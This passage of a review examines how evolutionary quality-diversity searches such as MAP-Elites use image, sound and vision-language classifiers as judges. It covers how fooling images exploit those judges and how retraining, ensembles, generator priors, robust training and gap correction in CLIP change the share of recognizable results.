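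The simplest test would be to show people champions for the same categories from MAP-Elites and from single-class evolution, without telling them which method produced which images. Neither the fooling paper nor the two psychology papers includes this test, so the case for a higher share depends on indirect arguments.

The argument in favour is that goal switching passes structure from one category to another. An image that becomes symmetrical because symmetry raises its score for "baseball" can pass that symmetry to a butterfly, which also needs it. Woolley and Stanley describe how early choices on Picbreeder, such as left-right symmetry, became the basis for more elaborate images. A search for butterflies alone might have got stuck on patches of orange and black before it found any symmetry. With parents from many niches, the search has more chances to combine an object's colours with something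 like its shape.

Higher scores might also bring a somewhat larger share of recognizable images, if the link that Lehman and colleagues found between confidence and recognizability in 3D objects holds for flat images. But among images that already score high, confidence can be useless for telling which are recognizable. In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues with the best and worst images of each category, the classifier was equally confident about both.

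The main argument against a change in the mix is that the same classifier scores every niche. A champion that supplies a parent for another niche may itself be an exploit, so the search can pass on a texture that the classifier overrates as easily as a useful symmetry. Even with better parents, each niche still keeps the image with the highest confidence.

Picbreeder is the best example of stepping stones at work, but it can't settle the argument because it had both many goals and human judges, and its success could be due to either. Its visitors kept a crescent or a dish because they liked it, whereas MAP-Elites keeps an image because a classifier scores it highly. Visitors who came to breed a specific thing often found the site frustrating, which suggests that the goals matter. But this compares two ways of using human judgment, and the innovation engine uses none.

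### A toy model of the share

A small model can combine the two arguments. It is only an illustration, and all the rates in it are invented. Suppose that the search produces high-scoring recognizable images for a niche at rate r and high-scoring exploits at rate e, and that both kinds have the same spread of scores. The top scorer is then equally likely to be any of them, so the share of niches with a recognizable champion is

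share = r / (r + e)

If r = 1 and e = 100, the share is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose searching many niches raises r tenfold, because of better stepping stones, but raises e only twofold. The share becomes 10/210, or about 4.8%, which is nearly five times as high, but over 95% of the champions are still exploits.

If searching many niches at once raises both r, the rate of recognizable images, and e, the rate of exploits, tenfold, the share of niches with recognizable champions stays at 1%. The archive still keeps only one image per niche. For half of the niches to have recognizable champions, r has to equal e. If e doubles, r has to rise 200-fold to match it.

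The assumption that recognizable images and exploits score equally well may be too generous to the recognizable images. Suppose one exploit in ten scores higher than any recognizable image can. A recognizable image then remains champion only if the search finds none of these exploits. The probability of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%, after 20 exploits and about 0.5% after 50. A longer or more efficient search would then both raise the scores and lower the recognizable share. The recognizable share would instead rise if good likenesses could score higher than any exploit but were harder to find.

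The model also gives a rough idea of how large an effect to look for. The classifier's label was the most popular of 48 choices for 21% to 25% of the 48 CPPN images, or three to four exploits for every recognizable image. If searching many niches had improved the ratio of r to e fivefold, as in the example, only about 5% or 6% of the images from single-class evolution would pass the same test. Comparing 100 champions from each method would probably reveal a difference that large. However, the fivefold improvement is assumed, and searching many niches may have left the ratio unchanged or even lowered it.

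### A thousand tastes in one model

A 2026 experiment comes close to testing the same question with a different judge. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes a copy of Picbreeder that replaces the visitors with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. In each session, the model started from random CPPNs or from an image in a shared archive, chose parents from a set of 15 images in each of 20 generations, and published one result.

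The researchers varied the number of personalities, which were short descriptions of different tastes written by a language model. They added one description to the instructions for each session. An image published under one personality could become the starting point for another, much as one niche's champion can become a parent for another niche. But a single model made all the choices, just as a single classifier judges all thousand ImageNet categories.

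To measure variety, they used a network to convert each image into a list of numbers, picked 100 images that lay far apart, and calculated how large equal spheres around them had to be to contain the whole archive. They call this visual coverage. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions that a model wrote for the images. Semantic recall measures how closely the best image in the archive matches each of 1,824 names of things, according to a network that compares pictures with words. Higher is better for all three. The averages come from *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, with six runs of 2,000 sessions for each setting of the AI version:

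| Who chose the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model without added personalities | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.089 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

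Going from no personalities to 1,000 closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between the model and human visitors. Semantic recall rose by only 0.001, which is no more than the uncertainty the researchers give for each figure. So a wider range of tastes made the images more varied without bringing them noticeably closer to known objects.

Coverage alone is a weak measure of quality, because random choice scored almost the same on it as the model without personalities. The best AI archives also score about as well as the human one on these measures, but the researchers found the human images sharper, more refined and more evocative. Networks compute all three scores, so their errors can raise an archive's score for images that mean nothing to a person.

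The archives with many personalities also accumulated nondescript, noisy images. In one region of the 1,000-personality archive, fine repetitive patterns recur under different personalities. These personalities had different preferences, but all of them used the same network to process the images. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns with the evolved fooling images and note that textures can satisfy the model's preferences as easily as objects can.

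## Which changes to the judge make more of the images recognizable?

One classifier scores every niche in an archive, so researchers have also tried to improve or replace that classifier. A better judge would raise the ratio of recognizable images to exploits, either by scoring exploits below good likenesses or by leading the search to likenesses it would otherwise miss. If a change lowers the scores of both equally, the median score falls but the archive keeps the same images.

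### A class for fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune first tried adding images that had fooled the classifier to the training data. They evolved CPPN images against one network, put those images in an extra category, and trained a new network on the enlarged collection. Then they evolved new images against that network.

For ImageNet, the extra category had 9,000 training images, about seven times as many as an ordinary one. Retraining didn't prevent fooling without this imbalance. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the median confidence of the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% when the larger category was used. The new network was as accurate as the old one on the original validation photographs, with an error rate of 42.6%.

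The researchers then gave the new network 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder. It labelled 45 of them (64%) as fooling images, although it had never seen CPPN images like them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* concludes that the network had learned features common to CPPN images. That could be a problem in the innovation engine, where every candidate is a CPPN drawing, though it may not matter for a classifier that sorts photographs.

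The softmax divides confidence among all the categories, so adding a fooling class can lower the confidence for a good drawing. Suppose a recognizable strawberry has a raw score of 12 for strawberry and 0 for the other 999 categories, which gives it a confidence of 99.4%. If the network adds a fooling class and the drawing's style gives it a raw score of 14 for that class, the confidence for strawberry falls to 11.9%, even though the drawing and its raw score for strawberry are unchanged.

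The training images may have made this worse. Half of the sampled fooling images came from the last generation of each run, and the researchers don't mention removing any that resembled their category. If a fifth of those were recognizable, about a tenth of the fooling class consisted of images the network should have learned to accept. People could sort the images first and label the recognizable strawberries as "strawberry". This would teach the network to separate images that resemble their category from images that don't, rather than CPPN drawings from photographs.

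The new network rejected 64% of likenesses, but it may not be a worse judge, because it may have rejected an even larger share of exploits. If it rejected 95% of exploits, for example, a larger share of the remaining images would be recognizable than before. But the search could then find new exploits among the images that the network still accepts. Someone would have to show people the new champions to find out whether the recognizable share rose, and the researchers report only the champions' scores.

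With handwritten digits, each network could learn to reject the old fooling images, but evolution found new ones that it accepted. The researchers trained a series of 15 networks, the first on digits alone and each later one with more fooling images. By the end, these made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the new images was above 97% for every network except the fourth (72.5%) and the seventh (76.1%), and it was 99.15% for the last. The researchers suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. If so, the lower scores on ImageNet depended on the same difference in style that led the network to reject Picbreeder's good drawings.

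### Averaging several networks

An image that exploits one network's quirks might not fool another. The researchers therefore evolved images against three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variant of AlexNet), and used the average of their confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, the images still scored at least 90% in 231 of the thousand categories, and the median score was 65.2%.

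An image that averages 90% must score at least 70% on every network, because the other two can give it at most 100%. So in nearly a quarter of the categories, the search found images that all three networks accepted. This is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than the earlier transfer tests, which used images evolved for only one network.

The median is harder to interpret because an image that scores 98% with two networks and almost nothing with the third averages about 65%. CaffeNet and AlexNet have nearly the same design, so many of the images with middling averages may have scored high with those two and low with GoogLeNet. The supplement doesn't give the three scores separately. Using the lowest of the three scores as the fitness would prevent two similar networks from outweighing the third.

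Averaging across the three networks lowered the scores, though these runs were also 1,000 generations shorter than the usual CPPN runs. It is unknown whether averaging raised the share of recognizable images. A picture that really looks like a strawberry should score well with all three networks, so averaging should favour it over an image that exploits only one. Dujmović and colleagues found that images accepted by many networks were no clearer to people, but they had removed the pictures that simply depicted their category. An ensemble would have to favour those pictures to help an innovation engine.

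### Limiting what the search can draw

A researcher can leave the network unchanged and limit the images the search can propose. An image prior is a preference for some kinds of image over others, regardless of the classifier's score. It is a rough substitute for p(X), the probability of the image itself.

The supplement to the fooling paper reports tests of some simple priors with gradient ascent on pixels. After each step, the program shrank every pixel's difference from the average photograph by 1%. A pixel that the gradient didn't change would lose about 63% of that difference in 100 steps, so only features that kept raising the score remained. The mean confidence was still 98.6%. In another version, the program also blurred the image slightly after each step to remove fine static. With stronger blurring, many categories never reached 99% confidence, but the researchers found some of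 the images clearer, so a more recognizable image can have a lower score.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these handmade rules with a second network, a generator G, which turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They trained G on the codes that a classifier's inner layer produces for photographs. From each code, G had to draw an image that resembled the original photograph, that produced similar features inside a classifier, and that another network couldn't tell from a real photograph.

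The search then changes the code y and leaves both networks as they are:

ŷ = argmax over y of [ Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here Φ_h is the classifier's score for the chosen category before the softmax, and ‖y‖ is the length of the code as a vector. With λ = 0.005, the second term slightly discourages extreme codes. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and three times the standard deviation of its values for real photographs. It improves the code by gradient ascent rather than evolution.

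Nguyen and colleagues describe the resulting images as almost real. Their main classifier, CaffeNet, is much like the original judge, so similar networks led to exploits in one space of images and recognizable objects in another. They conclude that the classifier captures much of an object's overall structure, contrary to the earlier view that such networks mostly learn local features. This conclusion would be wrong if the generator had supplied the structure, but they argue that it didn't.

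Codes from the classifier's earlier layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer, whose nodes receive input from the whole image, produced more coherent objects. The images looked worse when the researchers kept the same generator but used GoogLeNet or ResNet as the judge, so a generator may have to suit the classifier.

The researchers judged the images by eye and chose the search settings that gave the best-looking ones, so human taste influenced the result. With those settings, they found no correlation between a node's response to an image and how recognizable the image was. MAP-Elites would always keep the image with the larger response, even if it were less recognizable. Once the generator has ruled out most unrecognizable images, a higher score may not identify the better likeness.

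An innovation engine could use the same idea by storing the generator's input codes as genomes and mutating them. This would probably increase the share of recognizable images more than retraining or averaging would, because the generator limits exploits before images reach the classifier. But the generator learned from ImageNet photographs, so the champions might look like ordinary photographs of bananas and candles. For an engine meant to produce new kinds of images, part of the gain in recognizability would come from losing the strange drawings that CPPNs make possible.

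### Training the judge on altered images

A classifier can also learn to depend on features that are harder to fake. In ordinary training, the program adjusts a classifier to reduce its average loss, a measure of its error on the training images. Adversarial training first looks for a small change to each image that increases the loss as much as possible, and then trains the classifier on the altered image with the original label:

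minimize the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the change. Δ is the set of permitted changes, usually too small for a person to notice. The resulting classifier is called robust because small changes are less likely to alter its answers.

Two simplified classifiers show why this affects the search. On a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, both give "banana" a raw score 12 points higher than its rival's. The first adds up 154,587 values, as in the earlier example of static, so moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that hurts "banana" cuts the lead by about 15 and makes the answer wrong. The second uses only 1,000 values around the fruit, each with a weight of 0.1, so the same change cuts its lead by just 1. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the first classifier heavily and the second hardly at all.

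A search can gain 12 points from the first classifier by changing each pixel value by less than 0.008, which is too little for anyone to see. It can gain the same 12 points from the second only by changing the thousand values by 0.12 on average, which is enough to be visible. Using a robust classifier as the judge therefore pushes the search toward drawing something visible.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to make pictures. For each category they fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs, drew a random starting image from it, and used gradient ascent to raise the category's score. They showed randomly selected results, which they describe as diverse and realistic. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) also states that raising a robust classifier's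 score adds meaningful features, while raising an ordinary one's score makes imperceptible, meaningless changes.

The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the AlexNet that had accepted so many exploits. So a network's accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to how well it will judge images when a search is trying to raise the scores it gives them.

Part of the likeness may have come from the starting images, which already had the typical colours and layout of their category. The automatic measures also gave conflicting results. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, these pictures scored 259, while BigGAN, a network built to generate images, scored 233. On a measure that compares generated images with real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest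 that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can also raise other classifiers' confidence. If so, the Inception Score was open to exploitation too.

A robust classifier can still fail to learn whole objects. When the researchers trained one type of robust classifier only to separate horses from zebras, they found that it could rely on the background, and raising the score then failed to turn one animal into the other. A network that separates a thousand categories needs more features, but it can still ignore any that don't help to tell them apart.

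In an innovation engine, a robust judge should help most with directly encoded images, whose high scores come from thousands of tiny contributions. The benefit for CPPN images is less certain, because many of them exploit the classifier with large, visible patches of colour and texture. An orange patch on blue is a big change from a blank image, so a robust classifier might still classify it as a starfish. Santurkar and colleagues used gradients, so their results don't show what evolution with CPPNs would find.

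### Scoring a picture against words

AlexNet can score an image only for the thousand categories it was trained on, but the kind of vision-language model used as a judge in this work can score an image against any description. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and all the vectors have the same length. Training on a very large number of captioned pictures from the internet makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption more similar than those of mismatched pairs.

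The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

g(x) is the vector for the image and f(c) is the vector for the caption. The score depends on the directions of the vectors but not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice, even a well-matched image and caption score only about 0.3.

In *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, Tian and Ha (2021) used this score to evolve pictures made of 50 translucent triangles. Ten numbers describe each triangle (six for its corners, three for its colour and one for its transparency), so a picture's genome has 500 numbers. The program makes random changes to these numbers, scores the resulting pictures, and uses the scores to estimate how to adjust all 500. It doesn't need to calculate gradients through CLIP or the drawing software.

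The program guards in several ways against pictures that score well with CLIP only by accident. It averages the score over random crops, so a pattern can't depend on one exact position. It also fills the background with random noise, and limits each triangle's opacity so that triangles in front don't hide those behind.

After 2,000 steps, the prompts "Self" and "Human" had produced human-like shapes, and one for Disneyland had produced castles. Four runs with the same prompt gave clearly different pictures. Tian and Ha judged the likeness by eye and knew the prompts, so this was a lenient test of recognition. Adding detail by using 200 triangles instead of 50 improved a picture of a corporate headquarters, but one of Tokyo turned out poorly. Fifty large, translucent triangles can't easily form static, so drawing with them may have prevented some unrecognizable images that CLIP would have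 accepted.

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied CLIP to simulations in which simple rules produce moving patterns, such as flocks or cell-like blobs. In one type of search, they looked for rules that produced a final image matching a phrase. They found "a caterpillar" in one of these systems only when it had at least 1,000 particles. They often attributed failed searches to the system's limited range of patterns, not the search method.

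Another search by Kumar and colleagues is closer to the original idea of an innovation engine. A genetic algorithm mutated the rules and kept the set of simulations whose images were least similar to their nearest neighbours. The researchers tried three measures of similarity and found that CLIP gave slightly more meaningful variety than DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, and that both were clearly better than comparing pixels. This supports measuring novelty with a network, although the researchers also relied on their own visual judgment.

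### One image for many captions

CLIP can be exploited too. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that score high for many unrelated captions. Their first captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. One unrecognizable image, made by gradient ascent, scored about 0.54 for all ten captions.

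Evolution gave similar but weaker results. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of changes tend to help, searched the codes of an image-drawing network taken from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system. In 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, it tried more than half a million images. Each image's fitness was its lowest similarity to any of the captions, so an image couldn't succeed by matching only a few of them. The search also shows that having a network draw the images isn't enough to keep out exploits, since that depends on how much nonsense the network can draw.

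Freiberger and colleagues then evolved one image for 25 randomly chosen ImageNet categories at once. On each photograph's own label, the image outscored 97.92% of the real validation photographs in those categories and 74% of those in the other 975, which the search had not targeted. No single picture could be a good likeness of 25 unrelated things, so these scores can't reflect what the image shows.

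Such images would be a particular problem for MAP-Elites. AlexNet's softmax limits how many niches one image can hold, but cosine similarities don't. If an engine used them directly, one image could hold hundreds of niches and become a parent hundreds of times as often as an image that held only one. Putting the similarities for all the captions through a softmax would bring back the limit, but also the difficulty of telling one spaniel from another.

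Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between the two sets of vectors. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions, so real photographs never get very close to their captions, and an unnatural image can get closer. To narrow the gap, the researchers calculated the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector, and moved both sets towards each other by a quarter of it. They chose this amount to keep most of CLIP's accuracy. The table gives the share of real photographs in the 25 categories that each fooling image outscored:

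| How they made the fooling image | Original CLIP | Same image, narrowed gap | New image made for the narrowed gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent from random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Gradient ascent from a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The correction worked very well against the old images but much less well against new ones, as happened with the retrained digit classifiers. This time, however, the new images were less effective than the originals, so narrowing the gap did make CLIP harder to exploit.

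The researchers also trained a separate network to detect fooling images made from photographs, and it was 99.01% accurate on images it had not seen. That figure doesn't show how well the detector would work against a search trying to get past it. They found that two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable. SigLIP is a predecessor of the network used to measure semantic recall in the AI version of Picbreeder, so small differences in that measure call for some caution.

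### Letting a model choose

Newer vision-language models can choose between several images and explain the choice in words. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes a system that evolves organic three-dimensional forms this way, usually by having a model compare two at a time. The system doesn't need a single numerical score for all the forms, and the artist can read the model's reasons at every stage.

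Written reasons make some errors easier to find, but the model may still misread the images. In the AI version of Picbreeder, the model sometimes mixed up the images' positions or described them wrongly, especially when its instructions and history grew long. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, the model was instructed to aim for images that resemble familiar real-world objects. It bred some recognizable ones, such as a car and a skull.

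The choice of model made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in the main experiments, did better than the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which often settled on mushroom-like shapes. Smaller Gemini models tended towards fine, noisy patterns, and two Qwen models produced almost nothing else.

Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, noisy and uninterpretable patterns made up 10% to 20% of the archives with many personalities, though they were nearly absent in the other settings. Exploits made up a far larger share of AlexNet's champions on every one of the stricter tests. The comparison is loose because the archives also contain plain swatches of colour, abstract shapes and near-copies, which aren't noise but may not be recognizable either.

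The AI version of Picbreeder changed how images are kept and selected, as well as the judge. In MAP-Elites, a high-scoring image that doesn't look like its class can keep every later image that does out of its niche. The Picbreeder system keeps every published image and picks parents without requiring them to beat an all-time high score, which may explain some of its success. A useful experiment would replace only AlexNet and keep the CPPNs and the archive of a thousand niches.

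The researchers leave user studies to later work, but they suggest a test in which a model describes the same image several times and the program measures how much the descriptions differ. An image described as "a skull" every time is more likely to be recognizable than one described as a skull, a moth and a radio mast. This test resembles free naming, while AlexNet's softmax is closer to multiple choice, and a similarity score from CLIP is closer to asking whether a given label fits.

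The descriptions could be consistent and still be wrong, and if the test became the fitness function, evolution would favor images that exploit it. It would be safer to apply the test only after the search has finished, and to check its results against the answers of people who haven't seen the labels.

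## What happened when the method was applied to 3D objects, flowers and sounds?

Besides replacing the judge, researchers have changed what the genomes produce. Three later projects evolved solid objects, flowers for video games and short sounds instead of flat images. All three kept an evolutionary archive with a neural network as the judge, but researchers asked outside volunteers to look at the results only for the solid objects.

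### Objects scored from six sides

Lehman and colleagues tried to make three-dimensional objects using a classifier trained only on photographs. They used the encoding from EndlessForms, a website where visitors bred 3D shapes much as Picbreeder's visitors bred pictures. The CPPN receives three coordinates instead of two, and its main output is the density of material at that point. The program queries the network at each of the 8,000 points in a 20 by 20 by 20 grid, and an algorithm called marching cubes wraps a surface around the regions where the density exceeds a threshold. Three more outputs determine the surface's colour.

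The genome also has seven numbers that affect how the object looks in a picture. Four control the lighting and the shininess of the material, and three set the background colour. In short test runs, letting the background colour evolve raised the scores significantly, while letting the lighting evolve did not. So part of a high score can come from the background rather than the object.

The program takes six pictures of each object, turning it by 45 degrees each time, which covers six of the eight positions on a full circle. It also tilts every second picture by 5 degrees. GoogLeNet scores each picture for the thousand ImageNet categories, and the object's score for a category is the product of the six confidences:

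S = p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4 · p_5 · p_6

Multiplying the scores penalizes one bad view far more than averaging them does. Suppose one object scores 0.99 from five sides and 0.01 from the sixth, while another scores 0.60 from all six. The first has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.60, but its product is about 0.0095, against 0.047 for the second, so the second object takes the niche. An object that exploits the classifier from only one angle therefore loses to one that scores moderately well from all of them.

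This doesn't rule out exploits. A vase looks much the same from every side, so a meaningless texture wrapped around it could pass in all six pictures as easily as in one. Mirror-symmetric images gained a similar advantage when AlexNet scored flipped crops. The search often produced objects with rough rotational symmetry, such as a goblet, a joystick and a bubble. Lehman and colleagues say this is because many real objects have this symmetry and because it is the easiest way to score well from every side. The search also produced a conch, a mask and a Dalmatian, which are less regular, so it could find other shapes when a category required them.

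The main results come from two runs of 2.5 million objects each. One run took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. In the run with all the improvements to the search, 18.2% of the niches ended with an object whose confidence averaged more than 0.85 over the six views, compared with 15.1% in the other run. Half of the flat CPPN images in the fooling paper scored above 0.88. It is probably harder to score well from six views than from one, but the 3D objects also had a different classifier, a coarse grid and a different budget, which may explain some of the gap.

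### Twenty-three people and five prints

Lehman and colleagues published a gallery of high-scoring objects and thought most of them had a clear connection to their category. Because they had picked the objects themselves, they also ran a small survey.

The survey had 20 questions, each about a category for which evolution had found a high-scoring object. For each question, people ranked three pictures by how much they resembled the category. One showed an object that the classifier had placed in the category with more than 95% confidence. Another showed an object that had scored about 20% for the category. The third showed a distractor, an object that had scored high for some other, arbitrarily chosen category. The researchers recruited 23 people through a post on social media.

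People ranked both the high-scoring and the moderate pictures significantly above the distractors, and the distractor didn't come first overall in any of the 20 questions. If all three pictures had been equally likely to come first, the chance of that would be (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. So the objects bore some resemblance to their categories.

Ranking is a lenient test, though, because someone asked about bananas can put a yellow curved thing above a transparent ball without taking either for a banana. Zhou and Firestone's easiest test had the same weakness. Comparing the high-scoring pictures with the moderate ones is more demanding. Lehman and colleagues say that people's rankings generally followed the classifier's, but they report statistical significance only for the comparisons with the distractor. Their results therefore link confidence to recognizability most firmly when pictures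 given some confidence are compared with pictures given almost none. They are weaker evidence that raising a score from 20% to 95% makes an object easier to recognize.

The survey also showed people only the object's highest-scoring view, so it didn't test whether they saw the likeness from all six sides. The questions came only from niches where the search had succeeded, so the answers can't be used to estimate what share of the whole archive people would recognize.

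The researchers then had five objects printed in coloured sandstone and gave photographs of the prints to the same classifier. Many other objects had parts too thin to print, so they chose printable ones that were colourful and showed interesting features.

| Printed object | Classifier's first choice | Where a correct or related label came |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish | starfish | first |
| Mushroom | bolete, a wild mushroom | "mushroom" came sixth |
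| Jellyfish | conch | "jellyfish" came fifth |
| Hammerhead shark | hammer | "hammerhead" came eighth |
| Goldfinch | not reported | "lorikeet" came fifth, "hummingbird" ninth |

Only the starfish kept its exact label as the classifier's top choice, although "bolete" is a reasonable label for a mushroom. The other results suggest that some features survived printing, such as the bright colours of a bird. A print keeps the object's shape and surface colours but loses the background and lighting that evolved with it, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. Labelling the hammerhead as a hammer is perhaps the most informative mistake, because it suggests that the object had the outline of the shark's head but few of its other features.

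### Five thousand kinds of flower

Video games need large numbers of plants, but automatic methods tend to produce ones that look alike. For a master's thesis at the University of Idaho, Rumsey built software called the Diversity Engine, which was meant to fill an archive with flowers that were both varied and good enough to use.

It worked with two flower generators. One draws flat flowers from up to five rings of elliptical petals. Each ring has ten genes for traits such as size, shape and colour, and two more genes apply to the whole flower, so a genome has 52 numbers. The other generator, which is specialized software for making flowers, builds a 3D flower from 13 genes, including the number of petals and the height of the stalk, and takes one picture of it from above at an angle. Its output usually looks more like a flower than the flat generator's, which can look nothing like one.

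The judge was Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Rumsey retrained its last layers on photographs of daisies, dandelions, roses and sunflowers, and it then labelled 89% to 96% of the test photographs correctly, depending on the flower. Rumsey dropped tulips because the flat generator draws flowers from above, while nearly all the tulip photographs were taken from the side.

With only four categories, even a meaningless picture must score at least 25% for one of them. If the other three are tied, a category reaches 99% with a raw score about 5.7 higher than theirs, which is half the lead it would need with a thousand categories.

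The archive also worked differently from the original engine's, which has one niche per category and would have given Rumsey four flowers. A grid over the genes would have had far too many cells. Splitting each of 52 genes into just two ranges gives 2^52 cells, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Even with 50 genes, the computer would need 4,096 terabytes of memory just to record where each cell's occupant is stored.

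CVT-MAP-Elites, a variant of MAP-Elites, avoids this by fixing the number of niches in advance. CVT stands for centroidal Voronoi tessellation, a way of dividing a space into regions around central points:

1. The program generates many random points in the space of possible genomes.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 5,000 groups of nearby points and calculates the centre of each group, called a centroid.
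3. Each new flower belongs to the niche whose centroid is closest to its genome.
4. The flower enters the archive if that niche is empty or if it scores higher than the flower already there.

In other uses of the algorithm, the space consists of measured features of the result, such as how a robot moves, but Rumsey used the genome itself. This works well for the 3D flowers, whose genes correspond to visible traits, but less well for the flat ones, where similar genomes can produce distinctly different flowers. The thesis acknowledges that this does not strictly follow the rules of quality-diversity search.

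A high-scoring exploit does less damage here than in the original engine because it keeps out only flowers with similar genomes. A better-looking rose with different genes can survive elsewhere in the archive with a lower score. A person can then choose from the archive.

### Why the flowers were a mixed success

Rumsey compared CVT-MAP-Elites with an ordinary genetic algorithm that simply favoured flowers with high confidence. Both methods made the same number of flowers, and the figures are averages over five runs:

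| | Flat, ordinary | Flat, CVT-MAP-Elites | 3D, ordinary | 3D, CVT-MAP-Elites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers made per run | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Confidence of the best flower | 99.4% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Average confidence at the end | 99.0% | 76% | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| Niches filled | – | 80.0% | – | 96.8% |

The ordinary algorithm ended each run with copies and slight variations of a single flower, almost always a rose. CVT-MAP-Elites kept about 4,000 flat flowers or 4,840 solid ones per run, and its best flower scored nearly as high. Its average score was much lower, because a niche for an unpromising part of the genome space keeps its best flower even if that flower is poor.

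The archive also contained very unequal numbers of each kind of flower. The classifier labelled 68.0% of the flat flowers as roses and 2.0% as sunflowers. Among the 3D flowers, 0.2% were daisies. The niches guarantee different genes but don't reserve space for any particular kind of flower.

To find good likenesses, Rumsey used a perceptual hash to compare the flowers with one example of each kind made in the same generator. The hash reduces a picture to 64 bits that describe its broad pattern of light and dark, so similar pictures have similar bits. Rumsey kept flowers that matched the example for their category in at least 95% of the bits, allowing at most three to differ. About 400 flat flowers passed in an average CVT-MAP-Elites run, compared with a total of one in the ordinary algorithm's five flat runs.

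None of the 400 was a rose, although roses made up two thirds of the archive. One possible reason is that "rose" became the label for pictures that fitted none of the four categories. But the hash ignores colour and compares each flower with only one example, so a recognizable rose drawn in another style would also fail.

Rumsey describes the results as mixed, which is consistent with the figures. There was far more variety, but much of it scored poorly and came from one or two categories. The thesis ends with samples of flowers that Rumsey subjectively judged good or bad, for both generators and every version of the scoring. Nobody else rated them, so the thesis doesn't show what share people would recognize as the right flower, or as a flower at all.

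### Sounds that last half a second

The University of Oslo's sound engine is the closest of the three to the original design. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) describes it most fully. The judge is YAMNet, a network trained on almost 1.6 million ten-second clips from YouTube. Its 521 sound classes, which include instruments, animals, vehicles and kinds of music, serve as the niches.

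The CPPN produces a waveform instead of a picture. One input rises steadily from −1 to 1 over the length of the sound, and another oscillates at a rate that determines the pitch. Each node uses one of four common synthesizer waveforms (sine, square, triangle or sawtooth). The signals then pass through an audio graph, a network of components such as filters, distortion and reverb, which evolves along with the CPPN. Both networks start out very simple and neither learns from recordings, so any resemblance to a dog or a banjo has to come from selection.

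In each of ten runs, the engine made 300,000 sounds, each half a second long. Their total score was about 300, according to the University of Oslo, or an average confidence of nearly 0.6 per class. Most classes reached high scores, but musical genres such as flamenco and pop scored badly. That seems reasonable, since half a second is hardly long enough to make a genre recognizable.

A variation on the main experiment shows that these averages should be interpreted with care. Normally a sound takes every niche in which it beats the record, even if YAMNet gives it a higher score for another class. When Jónsson and colleagues let each sound compete only for its highest-scoring class, the runs filled just 57.4% of the niches. The remaining classes were never YAMNet's first choice for any sound in those runs.

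Runs without the audio graph scored lower and needed more complicated CPPNs. The researchers also found their sounds less pleasing when they listened informally. They suggest that the graph produces sounds people already know from classic synthesizers, so the preference may partly come from familiarity.

### From echoes to banjos

The sound engine switched goals frequently. To see how far apart those goals were, Jónsson and colleagues divided the classes into musical and non-musical groups. In a further set of runs, a new champion's parent came from the other group about once for every five times it came from the same group. An average champion's ancestry contained about 10 parents from the other group and 74 from its own. One line of descent that led to banjo and sitar sounds included a sound that had been champion of the "echo" class with a confidence of only 0.13.

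The search sometimes uses unlikely stepping stones, but it uses related sounds far more often. The ten single-class searches had no other niches to draw on, yet they scored at least as well as the main runs. Each made only 50,000 sounds, a sixth as many as a main run, but all of them were aimed at one class. In the main runs, a class supplied the parent for fewer than 600 sounds on average. For the original image engine, by contrast, Rumsey reports that the median score rose each time the number of categories increased, from one to a thousand.

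### The same sound at another length

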